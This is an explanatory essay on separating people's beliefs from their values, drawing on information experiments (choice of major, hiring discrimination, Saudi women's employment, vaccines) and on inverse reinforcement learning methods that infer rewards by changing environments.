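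To compare the influences on a choice, the researchers first treated every major as identical to humanities, so that the odds of choosing any of them over humanities were 1. They then added the real differences back one at a time. Students' own expected earnings raised the odds of choosing economics or business to 1.04. Ability lowered the odds by about 0.03, and working hours and marriage together raised them by about 0.01. Taste then lowered them to 0.76. For engineering or computing, earnings raised the odds by 0.03 and taste lowered them by 0.80. On this evidence, taste affects students' choice of major far more than the other factors do.

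However, "taste" in this model is whatever the measured beliefs don't explain. It includes the difficulty of switching fields, which may be why third-year students seem to dislike engineering and the natural sciences more than first-year students do. It also includes mistaken beliefs that nobody asked about. A student who wrongly thinks that engineers work alone all day will appear to dislike engineering, just as a manager's unmeasured stereotypes can be mistaken for taste when a gap in hiring remains. The method isolates how much students value earnings, but it doesn't show that everything else affecting their choice is a value.

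### Using random assignment as an instrument

Comparing people's choices before and after they receive new information requires a choice they can make twice. Students can revise an intention within minutes, but it is hard to repeat this with people who have just bought a house.

The before-and-after estimate also uses every change in a student's expected earnings, whatever caused it. In Wiswall and Zafar's data, students' mistakes about what graduates earn explain only about 1 percent of the variation in how they revised their own expected earnings. Careless answers are probably not the main reason for the rest, since a separate group who answered twice without new information gave very consistent answers. But some students may have used the survey to rethink their future, which could change both how much they expect to earn in a subject and how much they like it.

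Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher tells half the students one genuine salary figure for economics graduates and the other half another that is $10,000 higher. Students who hear the higher figure expect to earn $4,000 more on average, and their average chance of choosing economics is 6 percentage points higher. Dividing 6 by 4 gives an effect of 1.5 percentage points for every $1,000 of expected earnings. This is an *instrumental-variable* estimate. The instrument is the random assignment, which changes choices by shifting beliefs. Researchers usually calculate the estimate by *two-stage least squares*, which first predicts each person's belief from the assignment and then relates choices to the predicted beliefs.

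In the published 2025 version of their paper, Vilfort and Zhang point out that the exclusion restriction has to hold for the specific feature of belief that the researcher measures. Measuring students' average expected earnings may not be enough if they dislike risk, because a salary figure can also make them more certain about what they will earn. Using an active control group reduces this problem because it should leave both groups equally certain.

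### Whose response the estimate measures

The estimate of 1.5 points per $1,000 need not be the average effect across students. Suppose half of them care a lot about pay and have already looked up salaries. When they hear a figure $10,000 above what they expected to earn, they move only a fifth of the way towards it, so their expected earnings rise by $2,000. Each $1,000 raises their chance of choosing economics by 3 points, for a total of 6 points. The other half care less about pay and know less about salaries. They move three fifths of the way, or $6,000, and each $1,000 raises their chance by 1 point, which also totals 6 points. The average effect per $1,000 is 2 points, but the instrumental-variable estimate divides the average rise in the chance of choosing economics (6 points) by the average rise in expected earnings ($4,000), which gives 1.5 points per $1,000. It is lower because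 it weights students by how much they revise their beliefs, and the second group revises three times as much as the first.

Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, argues that people whose choices respond most strongly to changes in their beliefs often learn least from an experiment, because they had the most reason to research the subject beforehand.

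The choice of control group changes how much weight each person gets in the estimate. With an active control group, which hears a different figure from the treatment group, a person's weight is their learning rate times the distance between the two figures. If the two figures are the same for everyone, people with equal learning rates get equal weight, however wrong their initial beliefs were. With a passive control group, which hears no figure, people who already believed the treatment group's figure get no weight. Some of the rest should raise their beliefs and others should lower them, so researchers have to account for the direction in which each person should move.

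Vilfort and Zhang compare four common ways of doing this, two of which are sound. One multiplies the assignment by the sign of each person's initial gap (the figure minus the prior), and the other multiplies it by the gap itself. The first method gives someone whose prior was off by $20,000 twice the weight of an equally responsive person whose prior was off by $10,000, and the second gives them four times the weight.

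The other two methods also use the assignment on its own. They predict each person's revision from a straight line that need not pass through zero. Someone whose prior was slightly below the figure may revise upwards while the line predicts a fall, and the estimate then counts that person's response with a minus sign. In a simulation of 10,000 people, this happened to 14 percent, and these methods gave an effect of 0.039 where the sound ones gave 0.077. The simple average effect works out at about 0.17, so even the sound methods gave less than half of it. The simulated people whose choices depended most on the belief were also the most certain of it.

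Vilfort and Zhang then reanalyzed an experiment that told some firms that forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4 percent. For prices, employment and advertising, the sound methods gave effects between a third and two thirds as large as those from the other methods, and the effect on advertising was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They caution that negative weights may not be the only reason for the difference.

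### Estimating the average over people

Balla-Elliott proposes a different estimator, *local least squares*. In an active design, the researcher compares people with the same learning rate, estimates the effect for each rate, and averages the results so that each person counts equally. For the invented students, the estimates are 3 for the planners and 1 for the rest, which average to 2.

The estimate is easiest to make when everyone receives information, because the researcher can see how much each person's belief changed. With a passive group, which receives no information, the researcher has to infer how much people's beliefs would have changed with it, either from how uncertain they were at the start or from their other characteristics. In a before-and-after study, the method compares people who revised their belief by a given amount with people who did not revise it, and requires no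 theory of how people update. In an active design, the method leaves out people who ignore the information.

The table gives the results for six published experiments. Units differ between rows.

| Belief and outcome | Design | Standard estimate | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings by major, and choice of major | Before and after | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| House prices, and investment in housing | Before and after | 1.15 | 1.80 |
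| The gender wage gap, and support for equality policies | Active control | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Risk of recession, and expected risk of losing one's own job | Active control | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Economic growth, and firms' employment decisions | Passive control | 0.47 | 1.79 |
| Other people's protest plans, and one's own | Passive control | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The average over people is larger in five of the six rows. It is smaller in the last row, but both estimates there are imprecise. In the recession row, the difference is small and well within the margin of error.

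The first row is a reanalysis of Wiswall and Zafar's data. The new estimate of 0.87 is nearly three times the standard one, though its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5. Even the top of that range is below the 1.6 from comparing different students, so their warning about such comparisons still holds. Their conclusion that taste matters more than earnings probably holds too, but the gap is smaller than it looked. If the contribution of earnings to the odds of choosing business were three times as large, it would be 0.12, still less than half the contribution of taste.

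### Predicting choices under correct beliefs

Once researchers have estimated what people value, they can use the same equation to predict what people would choose if their beliefs were correct. Suppose someone like Erin would really earn $70,000 with economics and $65,000 with the alternative. If she knew this, her log-odds of choosing economics would be 1.22 × ln(70/65) − 0.50, or about −0.41, which is a 40 percent chance. Under her original beliefs, the chance was 30 percent. With correct beliefs and no distaste for economics, it would be 52 percent. Her mistaken beliefs therefore lower her chance of choosing economics by 10 percentage points, and her distaste lowers it by another 12.

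For a group, the researcher has to correct each person's mistake before averaging, and also needs the right average effect. Suppose all the students in the earlier example underestimate economists' pay by $10,000. If they fully believed the true figure, the planners' chances would rise by 30 points and the others' by 10, an average of 20. The instrumental-variable estimate of 1.5 points per $1,000 gives only 15. A university that just wants to know the effect of sending out the figure needs neither estimate. The students would only partly believe it, so their chances would rise by about 6 points, as they did in the experiment.

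Defining a correct belief is harder. Official averages describe graduates in general, and the New York students, who expected to earn more than average, may have been right. Wiswall and Zafar did not claim to know what their students would earn, but they resurveyed 115 of them in 2012. The students' beliefs and choices of major were closer to the answers they had given after seeing the information than to their earlier answers.

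They also estimated how much the information was worth to students by multiplying the change in the chance of each major by that major's value under the student's new beliefs. The average gain was equivalent to an extra $6,267 a year in earnings. A few extreme cases raise this average, which falls to $1,759 when gains and losses above $20,000 are excluded. The median gain was zero, and 22 percent of students appeared to be worse off.

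Some of those losses may arise because the measure counts earnings and ability but leaves out taste and later events that might change a student's mind. The measure would count Erin as a loser because she became more likely to choose economics after learning that it paid better than she had thought, even though she still expected it to pay $5,000 less than the alternative. Yet she would choose economics only if something, such as the good internship, made it the better option for her. If her new belief is correct, a measure that included such events would show that the information had made her better off.

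## Interpreting choices that do and do not change after a correction

After correcting a mistake, a researcher can usually observe whether people's beliefs changed and whether their choices did. The table shows the four combinations.

| Belief | Choice | What the result supports | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | The mistake was affecting the choice, and the size of the response helps to estimate values | The correction also changed something else, such as another belief |
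| Changed | Did not change | The person's values outweigh the new belief | The belief had little to do with this choice or moved too little, or the person could not act differently |
| Did not change | Changed | Something other than the measured belief affected the choice | The belief did change, but the question failed to detect it |
| Did not change | Did not change | The correction failed, so the researcher has learned nothing new about values | The person already knew the fact, so there was no mistake to correct |

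Suppose a patient who puts the chance of illness at 0.2 declines treatment. R must be below 1, so a/b is below 4, meaning the patient cares less than four times as much about the gain as about the loss. If the patient accepts a corrected figure of 0.5 and now wants treatment, a/b lies between 1 and 4. If the patient still declines, a/b is below 1, so an unchanged choice can be informative too. But a correction from 0.02 to only 0.05 reveals very little, because a patient who declines both times could still care up to 19 times as much about the gain.

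An unchanged choice is evidence about a person's values only if the correction changed their belief, the belief mattered to the choice, and they were free to act on it. A patient who cannot afford a treatment will decline it however likely they think the illness is, and so will a patient who thinks the treatment does not work.

### Dislike, accurate beliefs and mistaken beliefs in hiring

An employer may pay one group less because of a mistaken belief that its members are less productive, because of dislike, or because they really are less productive. Correct productivity figures would remove the reason for the lower pay only in the first case.

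Researchers often separate dislike from belief with an *outcome test*, which compares the gap in treatment with the real gap in performance. They attribute whatever the real gap does not explain to dislike, which assumes that employers know the real gap. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed 105 papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether dislike or beliefs were responsible, but only 7 tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

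An example adapted from their model shows what can go wrong. An employer estimates each applicant's productivity by giving the applicant's test score a weight of 0.8 and the average for the applicant's group a weight of 0.2. Men average 5, and the employer hires any man whose estimated productivity is at least 6, so men need a score of 6.25. A researcher observes that women need 6.75. Any of these three employers would set that bar:

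| What the employer believes women average | Estimated productivity the employer requires of women | Dislike of hiring women |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | None |
| 4.5 | 6.3 | Some |
| 5 | 6.4 | More |

If women really average 4.5, a researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will pick the middle row. That choice attributes dislike of women to an employer who has none but thinks they average 3, and it understates the dislike of an employer who thinks women are as productive as men but still demands more of them.

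Bohren and colleagues then ran an experiment that let them check the employers' beliefs. They recruited 589 people in the United States and India as workers, who each answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles, which listed age, gender, country and details such as a favourite sport, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The researchers picked one of these workers and drew a price at random. If the employer's offer was above the price, the employer paid the price and received one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly. Employers who care only about expected earnings do best by offering what they think the worker is worth, because the offer affects whether they hire but not what they pay.

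Each correct answer was worth one cent, so wages, scores and beliefs are on the same scale. "Younger" workers are those aged up to about 33, the median age.

| | Indians minus Americans | Men minus women | Younger minus older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in wage offers | 2.14 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Gap in actual scores | −0.65 | 3.32 | 0.37 |
| Gap that employers believed in | 2.72 | 1.89 | 1.84 |
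| Apparent favouritism, assuming accurate beliefs | 2.79 | −2.27 | 0.17 |
| Apparent favouritism, using measured beliefs | −0.58 | −0.84 | −1.30 |

An outcome test would indicate that employers favoured Indians over Americans and women over men. But employers thought that Indians had scored higher, when Americans had done about as well or slightly better. When the researcher uses the employers' beliefs, the apparent favouritism towards Indians becomes a slight preference for Americans, and that towards women shrinks by nearly two thirds.

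Even the last row may not measure taste. In all three comparisons, employers paid the group they thought stronger a smaller premium than their beliefs would justify. Employers who disliked risk or thought equal pay was fairer would do the same. The employers also stated their beliefs after setting wages, so some may have chosen answers that justified the wages they had set. But the researchers offered half of them a large bonus for accuracy, and those employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest. A more serious weakness is that an employer's belief about a group only weakly predicted that employer's offers, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.15.

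### What the hiring correction showed

The researchers next told the employers each group's true average score and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The premium for Indians halved, from 2.14 cents to 1.07. Bohren and colleagues argue that this response helps distinguish ignorance from a belief based on dislike, because someone who thinks badly of a group out of hostility is unlikely to change their behaviour when they see the figures.

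The remaining premium of 1.07 cents could reflect incomplete learning rather than favouritism. If employers went on turning the same share of a believed gap into wages, a learning rate of about 0.4, similar to rates found in other information experiments, would leave a premium of that size without any change in taste. The researchers did not ask for beliefs a second time, so we can't tell how much of the remaining premium came from beliefs that had not changed. They also acknowledge that some employers may have changed their offers to please them, though they found no drift in offers within the first round to suggest that employers were changing them simply with practice.

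The same correction widened the pay gap between men and women from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because employers had underestimated how much better the men had scored. The change is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, but clearer after accounting for workers' other characteristics. Correcting an employer's mistake can make pay less equal if the mistake favoured the lower-paid group.

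### How treatment changes as a record builds up

Researchers can vary how much employers know about each applicant instead of asking employers what they believe. In the earlier example, an employer who sees four test scores instead of one has less reason to rely on the group average, so the weight on that average falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. The employer who wrongly thinks women average 3 now requires an average score of 6.19 from women and 6.06 from men, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.13. The employer who knows the true average but dislikes hiring women requires 6.41 from women, a gap of 0.35. As the number of scores grows, the mistaken employer's gap shrinks toward zero, while the other employer's approaches 0.3.

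Bohren and colleagues prove that observing the bar an employer sets at two different amounts of evidence is enough to identify the employer's preference, but not exactly what the employer believes about the group. This method works even if those beliefs are wrong, unlike comparing true ability before and after a job test. Test results could not separate patients A and B because nothing limited how their values differed between illness and health. The hiring model does set a limit, because it assumes that a worker's value rises in a straight line with productivity, although an employer may demand more of women. The extra evidence also has to be of the same kind, because an employer who sees a degree as well as a test score may have separate beliefs about what a degree means for men and for women.

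Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, tested a related idea on Mathematics Stack Exchange, where users vote on each other's questions and answers. These votes add up to a reputation score that appears beside everything a user posts. The researchers wrote 280 original questions and assigned them at random to accounts with male or female usernames. Half the accounts were new. Research assistants had posted from the other half until their reputation scores were in the top quarter of the site. The researchers then reassigned the usernames at random, so that the records behind male and female names were equally good.

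Questions from new accounts with female names earned fewer votes and less reputation than those from new accounts with male names. Among established accounts, questions with female names did better.

A steady dislike of women would have lowered the votes they received at both stages. If every voter held accurate beliefs and knew that the others did, the gap could shrink as records accumulated but could not reverse. The researchers explain the reversal by proposing that some voters underestimate women and other voters know this. A voter who thinks that women have to write better questions to earn the same votes will infer that a woman with 150 points is better than a man with 150 points.

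As a second test, the researchers posted answers to other people's questions from another 140 new accounts, and found no significant difference in votes between male and female names. Dislike of the writer's gender should have affected votes on both questions and answers. Beliefs about the writer have more room to affect votes on questions, because voters can check whether an answer is correct but have to judge for themselves whether a question is interesting.

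A reversal could also happen if weaker women left the site faster than weaker men, or if women varied more in ability. The researchers found no sign of either in the site's records. Voters who liked rewarding successful women but not beginners would produce a reversal too, although this would not explain why women's first answers did as well as men's. The evidence for mistaken beliefs is good, but it is indirect because nobody asked the voters what they believed.

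### A correction that changed what people did

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives take a job. The low number of married women working outside the home could mean that husbands oppose it, or that they support it but think other men don't. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested the second explanation in *Misperceived Social Norms*.

Researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh to sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then paid participants to guess how many others in their session had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low.

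The researchers told half the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile app that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who were not told the number, 23 percent chose the app, compared with 32 percent of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Their rate rose from 21 percent to about 33 percent. The same kind of feedback did not change the rate among men who had not underestimated it. If the feedback had worked by drawing attention to the subject or hinting at what the researchers wanted, it should have affected these men too.

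Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the participants. In the uninformed group, 6 percent of wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1 percent had been to an interview. In the informed group, the share who had applied was 10 percentage points higher and the share who had been to an interview was 5 points higher. More wives in the informed group also seemed to be working, but the study was too small to establish this. The informed men still thought that more of their neighbours supported women working.

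This is the clearest case here of a belief and a choice changing together. The feedback told the men what others thought, but it may also have persuaded some of them that women should work, and the researchers did not ask for their own opinion again. Persuasion cannot be the main explanation, since the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start. Among the 65 men who had been opposed, sign-ups rose by about 11 percentage points, but with so few men this could be chance. Even a real rise might not mean that they had changed their minds, because they had underestimated the others' support by more than average and so had more to learn about what others would think of them.

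Many of the informed men who took the gift card presumably also supported women working. Their choice does not show that they were insincere, because a man has little reason to sign up a wife who already has a job or does not want one.

The 87 percent could be too high if men gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, the researchers let half of the roughly 1,500 men in a national online survey answer without revealing their view. These men saw lists of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Some lists included women's work and others did not, so the difference between the average counts gives the share who support it. That share was 80 percent, compared with 82 percent among the men who answered directly.

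A survey company then tried the correction on about 300 women looking for work, offering them a choice between phoning people from home and, for 20 percent more pay, interviewing people in shopping malls. Of those who heard nothing about men's views, 18 percent chose the malls. Telling women about the national survey raised that share by 15 percentage points. For these women, too, what looked like a preference for staying at home partly reflected a mistaken belief about other people.

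People can agree that women should be allowed to work without thinking that it is good for a family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely replicates the finding that people underestimate others' support for women working, but the patterns are markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. A husband who worries about how his wife's work would affect their children may not change his choice when he learns that his neighbours support women working.

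### A correction that hardly changed policy preferences

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues showed Americans information online about income inequality, tailored to their position in the income distribution, and about taxes on high incomes. Participants became much more concerned about inequality, but their views on most taxes and benefits barely changed. Alesina and colleagues' experiment on social mobility had a similar result.

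If a correction doesn't change people's views on redistribution, those views may come from values that don't depend on the facts. For example, someone may think that people are entitled to what they earn, however unequal the result. But views would also stay the same if people wanted less inequality and doubted that the government could deliver it.

Suppose two voters would each pay up to $500 a year for a programme that was certain to reduce poverty, and up to $700 after seeing the corrected figures. The programme costs each of them $300 a year. The first voter thinks it has a 50 percent chance of working, so its value to that voter rises from $250 to $350, and the voter switches to supporting it. The second thinks the chance is only 20 percent, so its value rises from $100 to $140, and that voter still opposes it. Both care equally about poverty and learned the same thing from the figures,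 but they differ in how likely they think the programme is to work, a belief the researchers did not correct.

Kuziemko and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Participants had little trust in government, and prompting some of them to think about its failings reduced their support for programmes to help the poor. The researchers also suggest that many people do not connect a social problem with the policies meant to address it.

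The estate tax was an exception, because support for it doubled when participants learned how few estates pay it. That fact directly concerns who would pay, so it could change people's minds without requiring them to trust the government to run a new programme or work out how a tax relates to inequality. This result makes it hard to argue that attitudes to redistribution are simply fixed. It doesn't show how much of the remaining opposition comes from distrust. To test that, a researcher would have to raise people's trust and see whether the facts about inequality then had a larger effect.

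### A correction that seemed to backfire

Many people avoid the flu vaccine because they think it can give them flu. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) found that 43 percent of people in a nationally representative American survey believed the vaccine could do this (*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*). They showed some participants a correction based on material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The correction reduced belief in the myth and made people less likely to think the vaccine unsafe. But among people who were already very worried about side effects, it reduced the intention to get vaccinated.

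Learning that a vaccine is safer should make it more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid illness. If people come to believe it is safer but become less willing to take it, the researcher cannot use the change in their choices to measure how much they value safety. Something else must have changed, or the result was due to chance. The correction may have reminded worried people of side effects in general, much as Conlon's reminders about a lottery made people respond to it more. Or people who did not want the vaccine may have lost one reason for refusing and looked for others.

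Later studies suggest that such reversals are uncommon. Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the flu experiment and did not find the drop in intentions. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably strengthened the mistaken belief. Haglin's study is the closer test, because Nyhan and Reifler's correction did improve beliefs and the drop was only in intentions. The original reversal also appeared in only one subgroup, where chance findings are more likely, so a researcher who sees a reversal should repeat the experiment before trying to explain it.

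### People who go looking for information

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who received the information. Outside experiments, people choose what to read, and those who read about a subject may respond differently from those who avoid it.

The Taiwanese vaccine experiment in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* measured this difference in November 2021. The researchers recruited 1,066 people through Facebook. Most of them ranked five COVID-19 vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each, and said whether they wanted reports on their top three, two, one or none. Depending on their randomly assigned group, they then received the reports they had asked for, reports on their top three whether or not they had asked for them, or reports on three vaccines picked at random. The researchers could then compare how people responded to reports they wanted with how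 others responded to reports they would have skipped.

People tended to ask for reports on vaccines they already thought effective and knew something about. For each place higher they ranked a vaccine's efficacy, they were 7 percentage points more likely to ask for its report. This can be sensible, though it may look like a search for reassurance. Suppose someone plans to take a vaccine they think is 90 percent effective, and expects a report on any other vaccine to change their estimate by at most 10 points. A report on one they rate at 85 percent could change their plan, but they have no reason to read a report on one they rate at 50 percent, because it could raise their estimate only to 60.

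People raised their estimate of a vaccine's efficacy by about 3 points more after a report they had asked for than after a report on a vaccine outside their top three. The difference was clear only when the report was better news than they expected, which suggests that wishful thinking may play a part.

Choices followed a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Receiving a requested report raised people's stated preference for the vaccine it covered by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, but did not make them willing to wait longer for it. Other reports had no detectable effect on preference. When people had said they would never take a particular vaccine, a requested report reduced refusals by about 18 percentage points. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because people had rarely asked to read about a vaccine they refused. The study also relied on what people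 said they would do, and 87 percent of them had already had at least one dose of some vaccine.

A health service that publishes such reports and follows only the people who read them would probably overestimate how much the reports would persuade everyone else. Non-readers who keep refusing a vaccine don't necessarily have strong objections to it, because they haven't read the information that might change their beliefs.

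The bias could go in the opposite direction on a different subject if, as Balla-Elliott suggests, the people who care most have already done their research. In Taiwan, people more familiar with a vaccine changed their beliefs at least as much as others did. Researchers can find out which pattern applies to their subject by asking people what they would like to read, then assigning the information at random.

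## Changing the task a person faces instead of telling them facts

Information can separate beliefs from values only if people take it in and believe it. An observer can also change the task, for example by closing a road or moving a destination, and record what people do next. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer what people want from how they act, have developed this approach furthest. They describe a task as an *environment*, which consists of the possible states, the available actions and the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state. A person's rewards should stay the same when the environment changes, so the observer can test the same values under different conditions.

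### What one environment leaves open

Suppose someone on a grid of squares always takes the shortest route to square X and stays there. They may value only X, or they may also value square Y a little less than X and never stop there because X is easy to reach. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses an example like this to show why behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions. Adding walls that lengthen the route to X can separate the two explanations. If the person chooses Y once X is at least 11 steps away and Y at most 4, then they must place some value on Y, and the distances give a rough idea of its value relative to X.

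Two ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the observer tries. First, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of the person's choices, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Second, a person who values all squares equally could do anything, including behave like someone with strong preferences. Amin and Singh treat the first ambiguity as a matter of units. They prove that an observer who can freely choose the dynamics can learn the rewards of anyone who isn't indifferent to everything, to any desired precision, up to those units.

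The method begins like a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the squares and lets the person either stay on a square or move to its partner, which shows which they prefer. One experiment can test all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best square. A second tournament finds the worst. On each remaining square, the person then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If they are indifferent when α is 0.3, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The observer finds the point of indifference for all these squares at once by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

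With 100 squares, the two tournaments take 7 rounds each, and another 7 experiments measure all the remaining squares to within 0.01, so about 21 experiments are enough. With 10,000 squares, the total is about 35. The number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of squares and ε is the error the observer will accept. The observer sets the probability, much as an adviser does by stating the chance of illness, so only the value is left to find.

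### Choosing among a limited set of environments

Amin and Singh acknowledge that an observer can rarely arrange for one action to take a person from any square to any other, so they also studied an observer who can only build walls. One simple rule for this observer is to always pick the maze that will rule out the most remaining reward functions in the worst case. They prove that this rule does almost as well as the best possible plan if the observer can run somewhat more experiments.

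They tested an approximate version of the rule on simulated walkers in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27 with the rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods of picking mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is nearly the full value of a small reward, so an observer using random mazes could still miss such a reward completely.

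Later theory reduced the number of environments an observer needs. If people choose partly at random but pick better options more often, an observer can infer how strongly they prefer one option to another from how often they choose each. Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can then be enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an observer can sometimes apply inferred rewards in a new environment without having identified them completely. The proof requires the tables of transition probabilities in the observed environments to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

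The observer still needs a way to choose which environment to try next, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) provides one. In its example, a person walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the person goes to the same goal every time, and the observer learns nothing about the other two. After each demonstration, the method works out which rewards are still plausible. It then selects the maze in which acting on the current estimate would lose the most, on average, compared with knowing the true rewards. This avoids using demonstrations to learn about squares that no sensible route would cross.

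Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting point from which a person's demonstration should most reduce uncertainty about the rewards. An assistant could also use this measure to select messages. In their simulations, a cruder rule, which starts the person wherever their next move is hardest to predict, failed on a grid that contained a jail square with no exit. All moves in the jail have the same result, so the person's choice among them is arbitrary. The rule selected the jail every time, and the demonstrations revealed nothing about the rewards.

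### A guarantee, and what it assumes

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee about how many demonstrations this approach needs. The method first goes through the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where the estimate is weakest. The error is the largest loss, under the person's true rewards, from planning with the inferred rewards in any available environment. After the warm-up, the upper limit on this loss is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up.

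In simulations with 100 mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that took 100 demonstrations when the observer went through the mazes in turn. This fivefold saving came from a version that skips the warm-up, and the guarantee doesn't cover that version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. When all the environments revealed the same things about the rewards, choosing among them didn't help. Active selection also can't reveal rewards that matter only in environments outside the available set.

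The guarantee assumes that the rewards are a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, such as the type of each square. It also assumes that the person chooses as well as possible under the new dynamics, apart from a known amount of randomness. This second assumption explains an odd result in the simulations, where the method often selected mazes with no route to any goal. A simulated walker who knows that the goals are out of reach moves at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same. But a real person might not know that the goals are out of reach and might linger near the walls around one, looking for a way through. The observer could then wrongly conclude that those squares are rewarding.

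### When the person does not know about a shortcut

Villin and colleagues allow for people who choose less well than the theory assumes, but their limit on the error then includes an extra term proportional to the shortfall, which more demonstrations from the same person do not remove. In a small grid, for example, a false belief about the dynamics can cause this problem.

| Home | Gate | Library |
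|---|---|---|
| Path | Hedge | Path |
| Path | Hedge | Path |
| Path | Path | Path |

Hana walks from home to the library. The gate is unlocked, so the library is only 2 steps away, but she thinks it is locked and takes the 8-step route around the hedge. An observer who assumes she knows the gate is unlocked concludes that she dislikes it enough to walk 6 extra steps to avoid it, when in fact she has nothing against it.

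Changing the environment makes the mistake worse. If the observer extends the hedge by two rows, the walk around it takes 12 steps. Hana still walks around it, so her apparent dislike of the gate rises to at least 10 steps. If the observer then blocks the path at the bottom, Hana stays at home, as if reaching the library weren't worth going through the gate. Each experiment rules out more reward functions, which is the purpose of the active methods, but the first experiment already ruled out the true reward function. An assistant that relied on the result would keep sending Hana the long way round.

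### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

The observer could tell Hana that the gate is open, but might not know which of her beliefs are wrong. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed a way to find out from her behaviour. The observer first sets tasks with known goals and infers from the person's actions what they believe each action does. The observer then uses those beliefs to infer the person's rewards in other tasks.

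For example, the observer could offer Hana $50 for reaching the library, minus $1 for each step. If she walks around the hedge and earns $42, when she could have earned $48 by using the gate, she probably thinks the gate is locked. The observer can then infer from her ordinary, unpaid walk that the library is worth at least 8 steps to her, but not whether she likes the gate.

This assumes that the observer knows Hana's goal. She would behave the same way if she disliked the gate enough to give up $6 to avoid it. The observer can make this explanation less likely by offering a larger prize and deducting $10 a step, so that avoiding the gate would cost her $60.

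Reddy and colleagues assume that people choose better actions more often, as in the logit model of students' choice of major. The value of an action in a given state is

Q = sum over next states of T(next state) × [R + γ × V(next state)].

Here T is the probability that the person thinks the action will lead to that state, R is the reward for getting there, V is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts later rewards. Belief and reward are multiplied, just as p and a are for the patient, so the same actions can fit many pairs of T and R. Standard methods set T equal to the true dynamics and solve for R. Reddy and colleagues first solve for T using tasks in which they know R, then use that T to solve for R in the new task.

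One training task is not enough, because if Hana only ever walked to the library, the observer could explain all her moves by supposing that she expects every step to take her straight there. That belief could not explain how she walks to the post office or the park. When she has several goals, a single set of beliefs has to fit all her behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also narrow the possibilities by assuming that people know what effects are possible but are wrong about which action has which effect. For example, a video game player might confuse the left and right controls but would not expect to jump across the screen.

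### The simulated and human tests

Reddy and colleagues tested the full method only on simulated people, who moved around a grid and had badly mistaken beliefs about what their actions would do. A standard algorithm that assumed their beliefs were correct failed to recover their rewards. When the researchers first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals, the same algorithm recovered the rewards accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together, without known goals, did better than guessing but much worse than the two-step method.

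In one experiment, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, so the researchers used that version's physics as an estimate of how players thought the game worked. Each time a player acted, the computer worked out where that action would have taken the spacecraft in the slower version, then chose an action that would take it there in the real game.

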